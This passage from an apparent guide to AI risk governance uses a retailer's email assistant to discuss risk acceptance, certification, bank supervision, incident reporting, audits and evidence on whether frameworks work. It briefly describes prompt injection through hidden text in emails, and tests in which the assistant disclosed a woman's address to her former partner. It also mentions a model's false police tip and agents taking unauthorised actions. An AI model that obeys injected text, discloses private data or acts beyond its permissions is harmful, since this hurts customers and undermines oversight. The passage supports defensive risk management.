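The bias row is harder because the people who bear the risk are outside the company. The chief executive can take responsibility for a remaining gap of one point, but he cannot consent to it on customers' behalf. He should know whether the gap could be unlawful, because his signature would not make an unlawful gap acceptable. He should also hear from affected customers and give anyone the assistant refuses an easy way to reach a person.

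Under EN 304 223, developers have to tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and operators have to pass this on to end-users. The retailer could, for example, notify customers that hidden text may deceive the assistant. Customers can do little with such a notice, so it should not count as a control that lowers the estimate.

A risk acceptance should expire on its set date, or earlier if a trigger occurs. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests. If the provider replaces the model in month two of a six-month acceptance, the finance director's sign-off applies only to the old system.

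### When not to deploy

In the NIST outline, organisations set their own quality metrics and are not expected to deploy a model that misses them. As with acceptance criteria, the rule works only if the organisation sets the metrics before it sees the results.

Not deploying is the right treatment when the residual risk exceeds the criteria and no affordable control will lower it, or when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and the organisation can neither estimate its likelihood nor limit its size. Sometimes the controls remove the reason for the project. If an employee has to read every email to check the assistant's refunds, the assistant saves the retailer little work.

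The retailer should consider what would happen without the assistant. Employees also refuse refunds unfairly, and the retailer can check its past emails for this. If staff refunded customers with imperfect English 6 percentage points less often than other customers, an assistant with a gap of 1 point would treat those customers better, so withholding it would not protect them. The assistant compares poorly with staff on the shared account. An employee who knows the warning signs might hesitate before telling a man where his former partner now lives, but the assistant often gave out the address in tests.

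The retailer can usually limit what the assistant does and reads instead of rejecting it entirely. For example, it can let the assistant answer questions about returns and pay small refunds, leave changes of bank details to staff, and remove delivery addresses from everything the assistant can read.

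## How risk management fits into a governance programme

A governance programme is the set of roles, reviews and audits that keeps the risk register accurate and makes sure somebody acts on it. The retailer's register lists an owner for each risk and an expiry date for each decision to accept a risk, but a year later the owner may have changed jobs, the monthly prompt injection test may have stopped, and the provider may have replaced the model twice.

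### Who does what

The board sets the risk appetite. It might decide to accept losses of at most €10,000 a month from false refunds across all the retailer's AI systems, and that the company will not run a system it knows to discriminate unlawfully. Managers turn these decisions into acceptance criteria for each system, which they could not do with a statement as vague as "we have a low appetite for AI risk".

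Each system's owner is responsible for its risks. The head of customer service runs the email assistant, so she keeps its entries in the risk register up to date, pays for the controls and is accountable for any losses. An owner needs the authority to change the system or switch it off. If the retailer assigned these risks to a data scientist, he would be responsible for refund limits he could not set.

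A risk function that runs no AI systems challenges the system owners' risk estimates. It might notice that the tester has sent the same 200 hostile emails for three months, which makes the filter look better than it is. These challenges have little effect unless the function can delay a launch or take a disagreement to the board. The function should not make the estimates itself, because it would then be reviewing its own work.

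Internal audit checks that all this happens, and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. An auditor might pick ten accepted risks and ask for each one's test results, signature and last review date. Many companies call this arrangement the three lines model. A small retailer can't staff all three lines, but its finance director could challenge the estimates and an outside accountant could do a yearly check.

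### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 arranges these roles as a repeating cycle, often called plan-do-check-act, which is also the basis of ISO's standards for quality and information security. For the retailer, one turn of the cycle might go like this:

1. The retailer defines which AI systems the management system covers, adopts an AI policy, and plans its risk assessments, treatments and impact assessments.
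2. It trains staff, runs the assessments and operates the controls.
3. It measures the results, carries out an internal audit, and presents both to top management for review.
4. It corrects whatever failed, looks for the cause, and changes the plan.

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body. Auditors first examine the organisation's documents and readiness, then visit to check whether staff follow the management system. The organisation must correct any serious failure to meet the standard before it can be certified, while minor failures usually need only an agreed plan to correct them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including their knowledge of AI.

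The certificate means that the management system met the standard in the sample the auditors examined. At the retailer, the auditors would check that somebody with the right authority accepted the injection risk and that the monthly tests took place. They would not normally send hostile emails themselves, or decide whether €200 a month is a tolerable loss. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while its assistant treats some customers unfairly, provided it assessed the unfairness, recorded its decision and followed its own procedures.

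Buyers most easily overlook a certificate's scope, which might cover the team that builds the provider's internal office tools but exclude the model it sells. Before relying on a certificate, the retailer should read the scope, check the expiry date, confirm that a recognised accreditation body supervises the certifier, and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls in use.

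Certification still has some value because it forces a company to name owners and hold reviews that it might otherwise postpone, and an outside auditor returns every year to ask about them. It is better evidence of a working process than a provider's own assurance, but the retailer needs test results to judge the model.

### EN 18286, a quality system for the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI, while EN 18286 uses the requirements of the AI Act instead. The October 2025 draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with those requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, in which quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under EN 18286, a hiring tool that recruiters like for its speed would still be of poor quality if it broke the Act's rules on data or human oversight.

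Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, whereas EN 18286 is for providers, mainly of high-risk systems. The retailer could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its work with the email assistant. EN 18286 would apply to the company that sells the retailer its hiring tool.

Under the draft, the provider writes a strategy for complying with each of the Act's essential requirements, including the risk management system of Article 9. For each requirement, it can choose harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own technical solution. The draft also covers matters specific to product law, such as monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

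A provider that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can build the draft standard's requirements into its existing processes. The draft encourages this, and an annex maps the clauses of one standard to the other. But the mapping shows only where the two standards cover the same subject. An ISO review of "AI performance", for example, might cover cost and accuracy but not whether the tool still complies with the Act.

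CEN closed the formal vote on EN 18286 on 11 June 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 4 August as the publication date. The entry listed the standard as not harmonised when the vote closed, so a provider should check the Official Journal before treating EN 18286 as giving a presumption of conformity.

### A separate AI programme or the existing ones?

Most large companies already manage fraud, privacy, cybersecurity and legal risk. They can add AI to each of these programmes or create a new programme for AI.

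On 4 November 2026, the US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, backed using existing programmes to manage AI risk. Its *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category" and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. The reasoning is that AI changes risks a bank already has. If an AI system approves bad loans, the bank has a credit risk, and the credit department should manage it.

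The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars, with human oversight and cybersecurity each appearing under two:

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A written list of what an agent may and may not do |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The harm if the agent's action is wrong |
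| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Measures that stop an unauthorised payment |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named executive who receives the incident figures |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | A tested way to keep serving customers when the agent is off |
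| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that the controls still work |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains two terms for human oversight. A "human in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The summary also notes that a bank's resilience plans may cover outside AI agents that reach it through its own channels. This will matter to retailers too once customers use agents to return purchases.

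An AI system's risk classification depends on its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the system decides or acts in place of a person) and the degree of human oversight, not on its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

The framework's risk tiers are illustrative, so a bank can define its own. A bank with three tiers might sort its systems as follows:

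| Use | Consequence of failure | Transfer of agency | Human oversight | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model drafts internal memos | An awkward memo | None | An employee edits every draft | Low |
| Model recommends whether to grant a loan | An unfair refusal | Partial | An employee decides | Medium |
| Rules-based agent starts payments | Money goes to the wrong account | Full | An employee sees a daily summary | High |

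If the employee approves almost everything without really checking, the middle row belongs in the top tier, as in the retailer's ranking by consequence and autonomy.

The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably do so anyway, since their examiners will be using it.

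NIST's draft SP 800-221r1 on enterprise risk, open for comment until 7 December 2026, also puts AI inside a larger programme alongside other technology risks. The draft goes further than the OCC, which implies no requirement to add up a bank's AI risks. It also makes cybersecurity governance central to all risk management activities. That suits prompt injection and data poisoning, but a security team may have little to contribute on bias, such as when a hiring tool marks down people with career breaks.

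### The case for a separate programme

Existing programmes may not fit AI. In April 2026, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance from three US bank regulators and withdrew the earlier guidance on models. The new principles do not apply to generative or agentic AI, as the November framework confirms. According to an opinion article in American Banker, the old guidance was a poor fit for language models because it was written for deterministic statistical models, but removing it without a replacement was dangerous. The framework has since filled part of that gap for examiners. Banks still have no stated expectations to meet, so a bank's existing model programme may not cover its newest systems.

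Separate registers can also hide a shared cause. Suppose the retailer runs four AI systems in four departments, all built on one provider's model. Each department estimates a 5% chance a year that a faulty model update will cost it €50,000. The total expected loss is €10,000 a year, whether or not the failures are linked. But the chance of losing €200,000 in one year is about 1 in 160,000 (0.05^4) if the failures are independent, and 1 in 20 if one bad update breaks all four systems. Each department's register would correctly list a €50,000 risk, but none would show that the company could lose €200,000 at once.

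Some AI risks do not clearly belong to any one team. If an assistant pays refunds for a reason nobody foresaw, the fraud, security and compliance teams may each assume that another team is responsible.

With a fully separate programme, the fraud team and the AI team may set different limits for the same refunds, and managers may come to regard anything involving AI as somebody else's job. A company like the retailer would probably do best to leave decisions with the existing owners and give one small team the jobs that cross departments: the inventory of AI systems, the shared tests, and the list of which systems depend on which provider. A company that develops the most capable models has a better reason for a separate programme, because its agents can pose risks to strangers that no ordinary department is responsible for managing.

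### When to reassess

A risk estimate describes a system at one point in time. The retailer should repeat the relevant part of the assessment after any of these changes:

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour may differ | Injection, bias and general tests, before the switch |
| New tool or permission | The same mistake can do more harm | The inventory and the severity estimates |
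| New data source | It may carry hostile text, or represent some groups badly | Threat lists, provenance checks and paired tests |
| Incident, near miss or pattern of complaints | An estimate may have been wrong | The affected row, and others with the same cause |

For high-risk systems, the AI Act has a stricter concept, "substantial modification", which covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. A provider can plan yearly retraining of the hiring tool in advance, within limits it has tested. Selling the same tool for choosing which employees to dismiss would change its purpose. A small edit to the standing instructions of the retailer's assistant would be far below this legal threshold but could still make the assistant vulnerable, so the retailer's own triggers need to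 be more sensitive.

Routine monitoring catches unannounced changes, but slowly. Suppose an employee reads 50 of the assistant's replies each week and usually finds 1% of them bad, until the provider changes the model without notice and the rate rises to 4%. An alarm that goes off at five or more bad replies in four weeks has about a 90% chance of catching the change within four weeks, and about a 5% chance of going off in a normal four-week period. But the assistant answers about 7,700 emails in four weeks, so about 230 additional bad replies will have gone out by then. A test before the switch would have prevented them, which is a good reason to insist on advance notice in the provider's contract.

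Averages can also hide the events that matter most. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. One disclosed address would not move the retailer's average, so a single case should trigger the alarm.

### NIST's proof and what follows from it

NIST's June 2026 proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and NIST presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

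Gödel studied formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. In its modern form, his first incompleteness theorem makes three assumptions: the system never proves a contradiction, a computer could check its proofs, and the system can express basic arithmetic. Every such system contains a statement that it can neither prove nor refute. Adding that statement as an axiom creates a larger system, which contains another statement of the same kind.

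In the comparison with security, the axioms correspond to a set of safeguards, the gap to an attack they miss, and the new axiom to an update. To be more than a comparison, a Gödel-style argument has to treat the safeguards as a fixed set of rules. It also needs inputs that can describe those rules, because Gödel's construction uses a statement that refers to its own provability.

A language model that accepts any text comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Real models read inputs of limited length, however, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Somebody could in theory check them all, but there are far too many to check in practice. Incompleteness theorems don't prevent proofs about simple components. For example, a programmer can prove that a short payment program never refunds more than €200 per email.

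If no fixed set of safeguards can be complete, an organisation should not treat one passed test as permanent proof of security. Monitoring and updating will not necessarily make the system secure either, since the updated safeguards and the monitor are also incomplete. An impossibility result of this kind also does not establish how often gaps will be found. A remaining gap might go undiscovered for a century or be found within days by someone with little expertise.

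The case for continuous monitoring therefore depends on three claims that the impossibility theorem does not prove: attackers keep finding new methods, monitoring detects some of them, and updates arrive in time to prevent harm. The history of prompt injection supports the first claim well. The theorem supports limiting what a system can do just as well as it supports monitoring.

### Incidents and the duty to report them

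An incident procedure has to work before anyone knows what caused the incident. The retailer should decide in advance who can cut the assistant off from the payment system, who saves the logs, who tells the affected customers, and who checks afterwards whether the risk register was wrong. The reviewer should also check similar systems, because the fault may be in the model they share.

US guidance on such procedures is still developing. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and published the findings in November as IR 8621. The report is broader than the October key practices, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future work includes updating NIST's general incident response guidelines (SP 800-61) and finding better ways to collect evidence and share information.

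Reporting is already a legal matter in the EU. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets outer limits, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident:

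- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 15 days in other cases

These limits will matter once the postponed high-risk rules apply. They suit accidents better than bias. Unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could be a serious incident, but no single rejection reveals it, and a provider could spend months debating whether a gap in its test results amounts to awareness of an incident. The provider should decide beforehand what result would start the time limit.

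The retailer's email assistant is probably not high-risk, so a false refund would not trigger Article 73. Disclosing a woman's address to her violent former partner would still be a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The retailer would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach and warn the woman without undue delay.

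Under both laws, the deadline begins when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so it does not make up for slow detection, which caused most of the delay in the Medicare case.

### How providers and deployers divide the work

The AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between the company that provides it and the one that uses it. For the hiring tool, the main division is:

| Task | Provider of the tool | Retailer, as deployer |
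|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Runs the Article 9 process for the tool's whole life | Follows the instructions for use |
| Data | Checks the training and test data | Makes sure that inputs under its control suit the purpose |
| Human oversight | Designs the tool so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people with authority to intervene |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
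| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on performance after sale | Watches the tool in use and informs the provider of risks |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the authority | Informs the provider immediately, then the authority |

The retailer and the provider each hold evidence that the other needs. The retailer knows which applicants its recruiters rejected, and whether anyone read past the first twenty names. The provider knows what changed in the latest version and whether other customers have complained. If the retailer refuses to share outcomes because they contain personal data, the provider may miss a pattern across its customers. The contract should specify which data they exchange, how quickly, and how they anonymise it.

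The law leaves more to the contract for systems that are not high-risk, such as the email assistant. After any false refund, the provider may argue that the retailer connected the model to its payment system at its own risk, and the retailer may argue that it could not have tested for a weakness it did not know about. Both arguments have some merit. US practice is no more settled, since NIST says the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need to be clarified.

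### Outside audits under the White House accord

The retailer cannot inspect its provider's training or internal tests, but an independent auditor might be able to. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Large companies use a similar arrangement of owners, auditors and directors for other risks.

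In early December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

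On these dates, the companies will choose auditors before they have settled the standards for their controls. This is awkward because the draft of EN 18286 defines an audit as an independent process for determining how far an organisation meets "audit criteria". Starting early is reasonable because hiring takes time, but the first audits will mean little until the criteria exist. If each company writes its own criteria, all six could pass their audits while meeting different standards.

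Another weakness is that companies pay their own auditors and can replace them. Financial auditing has faced the same problem, and lawmakers responded with rules on independence, professional licensing and public oversight of audit firms. AI auditing has little of this so far. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine. A binding version could set common criteria and require auditors to publish at least a summary of their findings.

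A published audit summary would help the retailer more than a statement that an audit took place, because the retailer could see which model versions the auditor examined, whether the auditor ran its own injection tests or only read the company's results, and which problems the company had not yet fixed.

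## Evidence that the frameworks reduce risk

An auditor can check that the retailer follows a framework, but the retailer also wants to know whether following it leads to fewer false refunds and fairer decisions. Four kinds of evidence are relevant. Coverage is whether a framework deals with a given risk, adoption is how many organisations say they use it, compliance is whether they do what it requires, and outcomes are the harms that follow. Good results on the first three would be encouraging, but thieves could still collect as many refunds as before.

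### Coverage

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examined three documents that some organisations use as security guides: NIST's AI RMF, the UK data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line and logged every provision that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. NIST, for example, leaves the term "acceptable limits" undefined, so two companies could read it very differently. They logged 136 concerns, rated each for probability and severity, and asked four industry experts to check a subset.

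The main finding is that the AI RMF leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the UK toolkit. But "unaddressed" means only that the researchers rated a concern as high or extremely high risk. They did not check which known attacks each framework would stop. Because the measure is a percentage, a document with 100 concerns, half of them serious, looks better (50%) than a document with only two concerns, both serious (100%).

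The published percentages also differ from those that the paper's own counts give:

| Document | Concerns logged | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

By these counts, the three documents are almost equal, so the published ranking no longer holds. Madhavan and colleagues revised their abstract in July 2025 but kept the original percentages.

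The five researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, but neither their agreement nor the paper's real-world examples show that the concerns lead to breaches. One example, the 2015 hack of the health insurer Anthem, happened eight years before NIST published its framework. The paper is more credible in its qualitative finding that much of the guidance is too vague for anyone to tell whether an organisation has followed it.

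Other comparisons depend just as heavily on their authors' judgement. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) rates five frameworks against the causes of failure in public bodies. All five get "None" for shadow AI, which is employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Another rater might have given the AI RMF "Partial", since it calls for an inventory of AI systems, and compiling one can reveal unapproved tools. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes a method based on rules that a computer can run, then compares it with existing frameworks on eight dimensions. The AI RMF gets "No" on three, but NIST never set out to write executable rules, so the result mainly reflects the choice of dimensions.

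A better test would start from a published list of attacks, such as NIST's index. Several teams would apply one framework to the same system, and outsiders would record which attacks were stopped by the controls each team chose. This would also measure how much the result depends on who applies the framework.

### Adoption

NIST does not certify users of the AI RMF, so anyone counting them has to rely on companies' own reports. A retailer that once filled in a spreadsheet based on the framework and one that tests its assistant every month could both honestly say they use it. A software vendor that polls its own customers will probably find that most of them use the framework its product supports. A useful survey would therefore include a definition of use and a description of the respondents.

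Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to count because certification bodies issue them, but a total would be hard to interpret because their scopes differ. It would also miss organisations that follow the standard without paying for an audit.

### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some of the best evidence on how organisations respond to an AI rule. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if its tool has an impact ratio of 0.5.

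For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The search and some follow-up emails covered 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough influence, for example by weighting a score more heavily than any other criterion. The employer makes that judgement itself, so two shops could use the same ranking tool and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be withholding a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation, in which outsiders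 cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

Some employers are probably withholding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low ratio can help an applicant sue, so an employer's lawyer may see the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day as the smaller risk.

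In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study's figure of nine low ratios in 386, because each audit contains many ratios. If those nine fell at random among that study's 13 distinct reports, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

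The published ratios are hard to trust because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever the audits disclosed enough data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assigned the unknown applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

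A few audits of hiring tools used made-up applicants, and in at least one case a random-number function generated their scores. Such an audit can satisfy a requirement to publish impact ratios, but it doesn't measure how the tool treats real applicants.

The state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department responsible.

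These results reflect weak enforcement of the law, but enforcement may be getting stronger. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. If many more audits appear, researchers will still need to determine whether employers are complying better or using more tools.

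### Scores for AI developers' safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on 65 criteria. Each criterion is scored from 0% (no evidence) to 100% (the highest standard). Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

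The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and the rankings depend on the rater. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Some raters also count a company's safety research and the information it publishes about its models.

*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies in six domains for the Summer 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Anthropic came first, although AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole did badly on "existential" threats. Anthropic also had the highest scores for risk governance and risk treatment in the study with 65 criteria, so its lead in those areas does not depend on a single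 method.

These scores can go out of date quickly. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The scores are also based mostly on what companies write down, and the study with 65 criteria assumes that a better framework lowers risk.

### Outcomes

None of these studies or scores measures whether harm has fallen. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

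AI incidents are also hard to count. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that the main incident databases are voluntary and use different definitions. Companies that look harder for incidents also find more of them. Anthropic disclosed its model's false police tip, which a developer that never checked its logs would have missed. If well-governed companies detect and report more incidents, a simple count could make good governance appear to increase risk.

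Older security standards have a longer record than AI frameworks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the software company SolarWinds held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations, two common forms of security assurance, throughout the time that attackers had compromised its software build system. A single case is weak evidence against certification, because certification could halve the number of breaches and still leave many like this one.

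The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government has cited insurance data in which organisations with these controls made 92% fewer claims. Some of that difference may exist because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

Suppose that the certificate has no effect, and that 1% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 90% of certified companies are careful, compared with 20% of the rest, then 1.4% of certified companies and 4.2% of the others make a claim, a difference of two-thirds. For differences in carefulness to explain the whole 92%, careful companies would have to be at least 12.5 times less likely to claim than careless ones. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably do some good. However, some small organisations get insurance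 along with their certificate and may forget they have it, which could also lower the claim rate among certified companies.

Cyber Essentials also prescribes specific controls, whereas the AI RMF leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. The record of Cyber Essentials is therefore better evidence for measures like the retailer's refund cap than for a general risk management process.

### The paperwork criticism

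Critics argue that frameworks mainly produce paperwork, and the New York audits support this criticism. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version seems to have omitted how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Paperwork such as the retailer's risk register also takes time that employees could spend testing the assistant.

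Defenders reply that written records assign responsibility and make failures traceable. State auditors could find the 17 potential problems because the law required employers to publish their audits. Similarly, a written list of recommendations from 2023 made it possible to check New York City's progress on governing its own use of AI. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city has only partially implemented them.

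Records help, as the defenders say, but only if somebody acts on what they show. Records can also discourage honesty, as with the employers who paid for audits and kept them private. The retailer's register is most useful if an outsider can compare it with how the assistant actually behaves.

### A study that could settle the question

A randomised trial could separate the effect of a framework from the effect of being a careful company. Researchers might recruit 300 companies that run similar customer-service assistants and want help managing the risks. They would assign 100 at random to adopt the AI RMF. Another 100 would get the same budget for specific controls, such as refund caps, without the framework. The remaining 100 would wait a year for help. The researchers would need the second group to tell whether the framework helped or whether any company given money and attention would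 improve.

Outside testers should measure the results, so that the findings don't depend on what the companies report. At the start and after a year, testers who don't know which company is in which group would send every assistant the same new hostile emails and the same pairs of complaints, one in polished English and one in imperfect English. With the companies' consent, they would also stage a harmless fault and time how long somebody takes to stop the assistant.

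If 40% of the assistants in the waiting group pay at least one false refund during the test and the framework cuts this to 20%, a trial with 100 companies in each group would have almost a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the framework only cuts it to 35%, the trial would need about 1,500 companies in each group for an 80% chance. If the trial instead counted real incidents, and 2% of companies had a serious one each year, it would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the framework halves that rate.

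There are too few developers of the most capable models for a randomised trial. Researchers could instead follow each developer over time and compare how long it takes to discover unauthorised actions by its agents before and after changing its safety framework. They would need an independent auditor with access to the logs.
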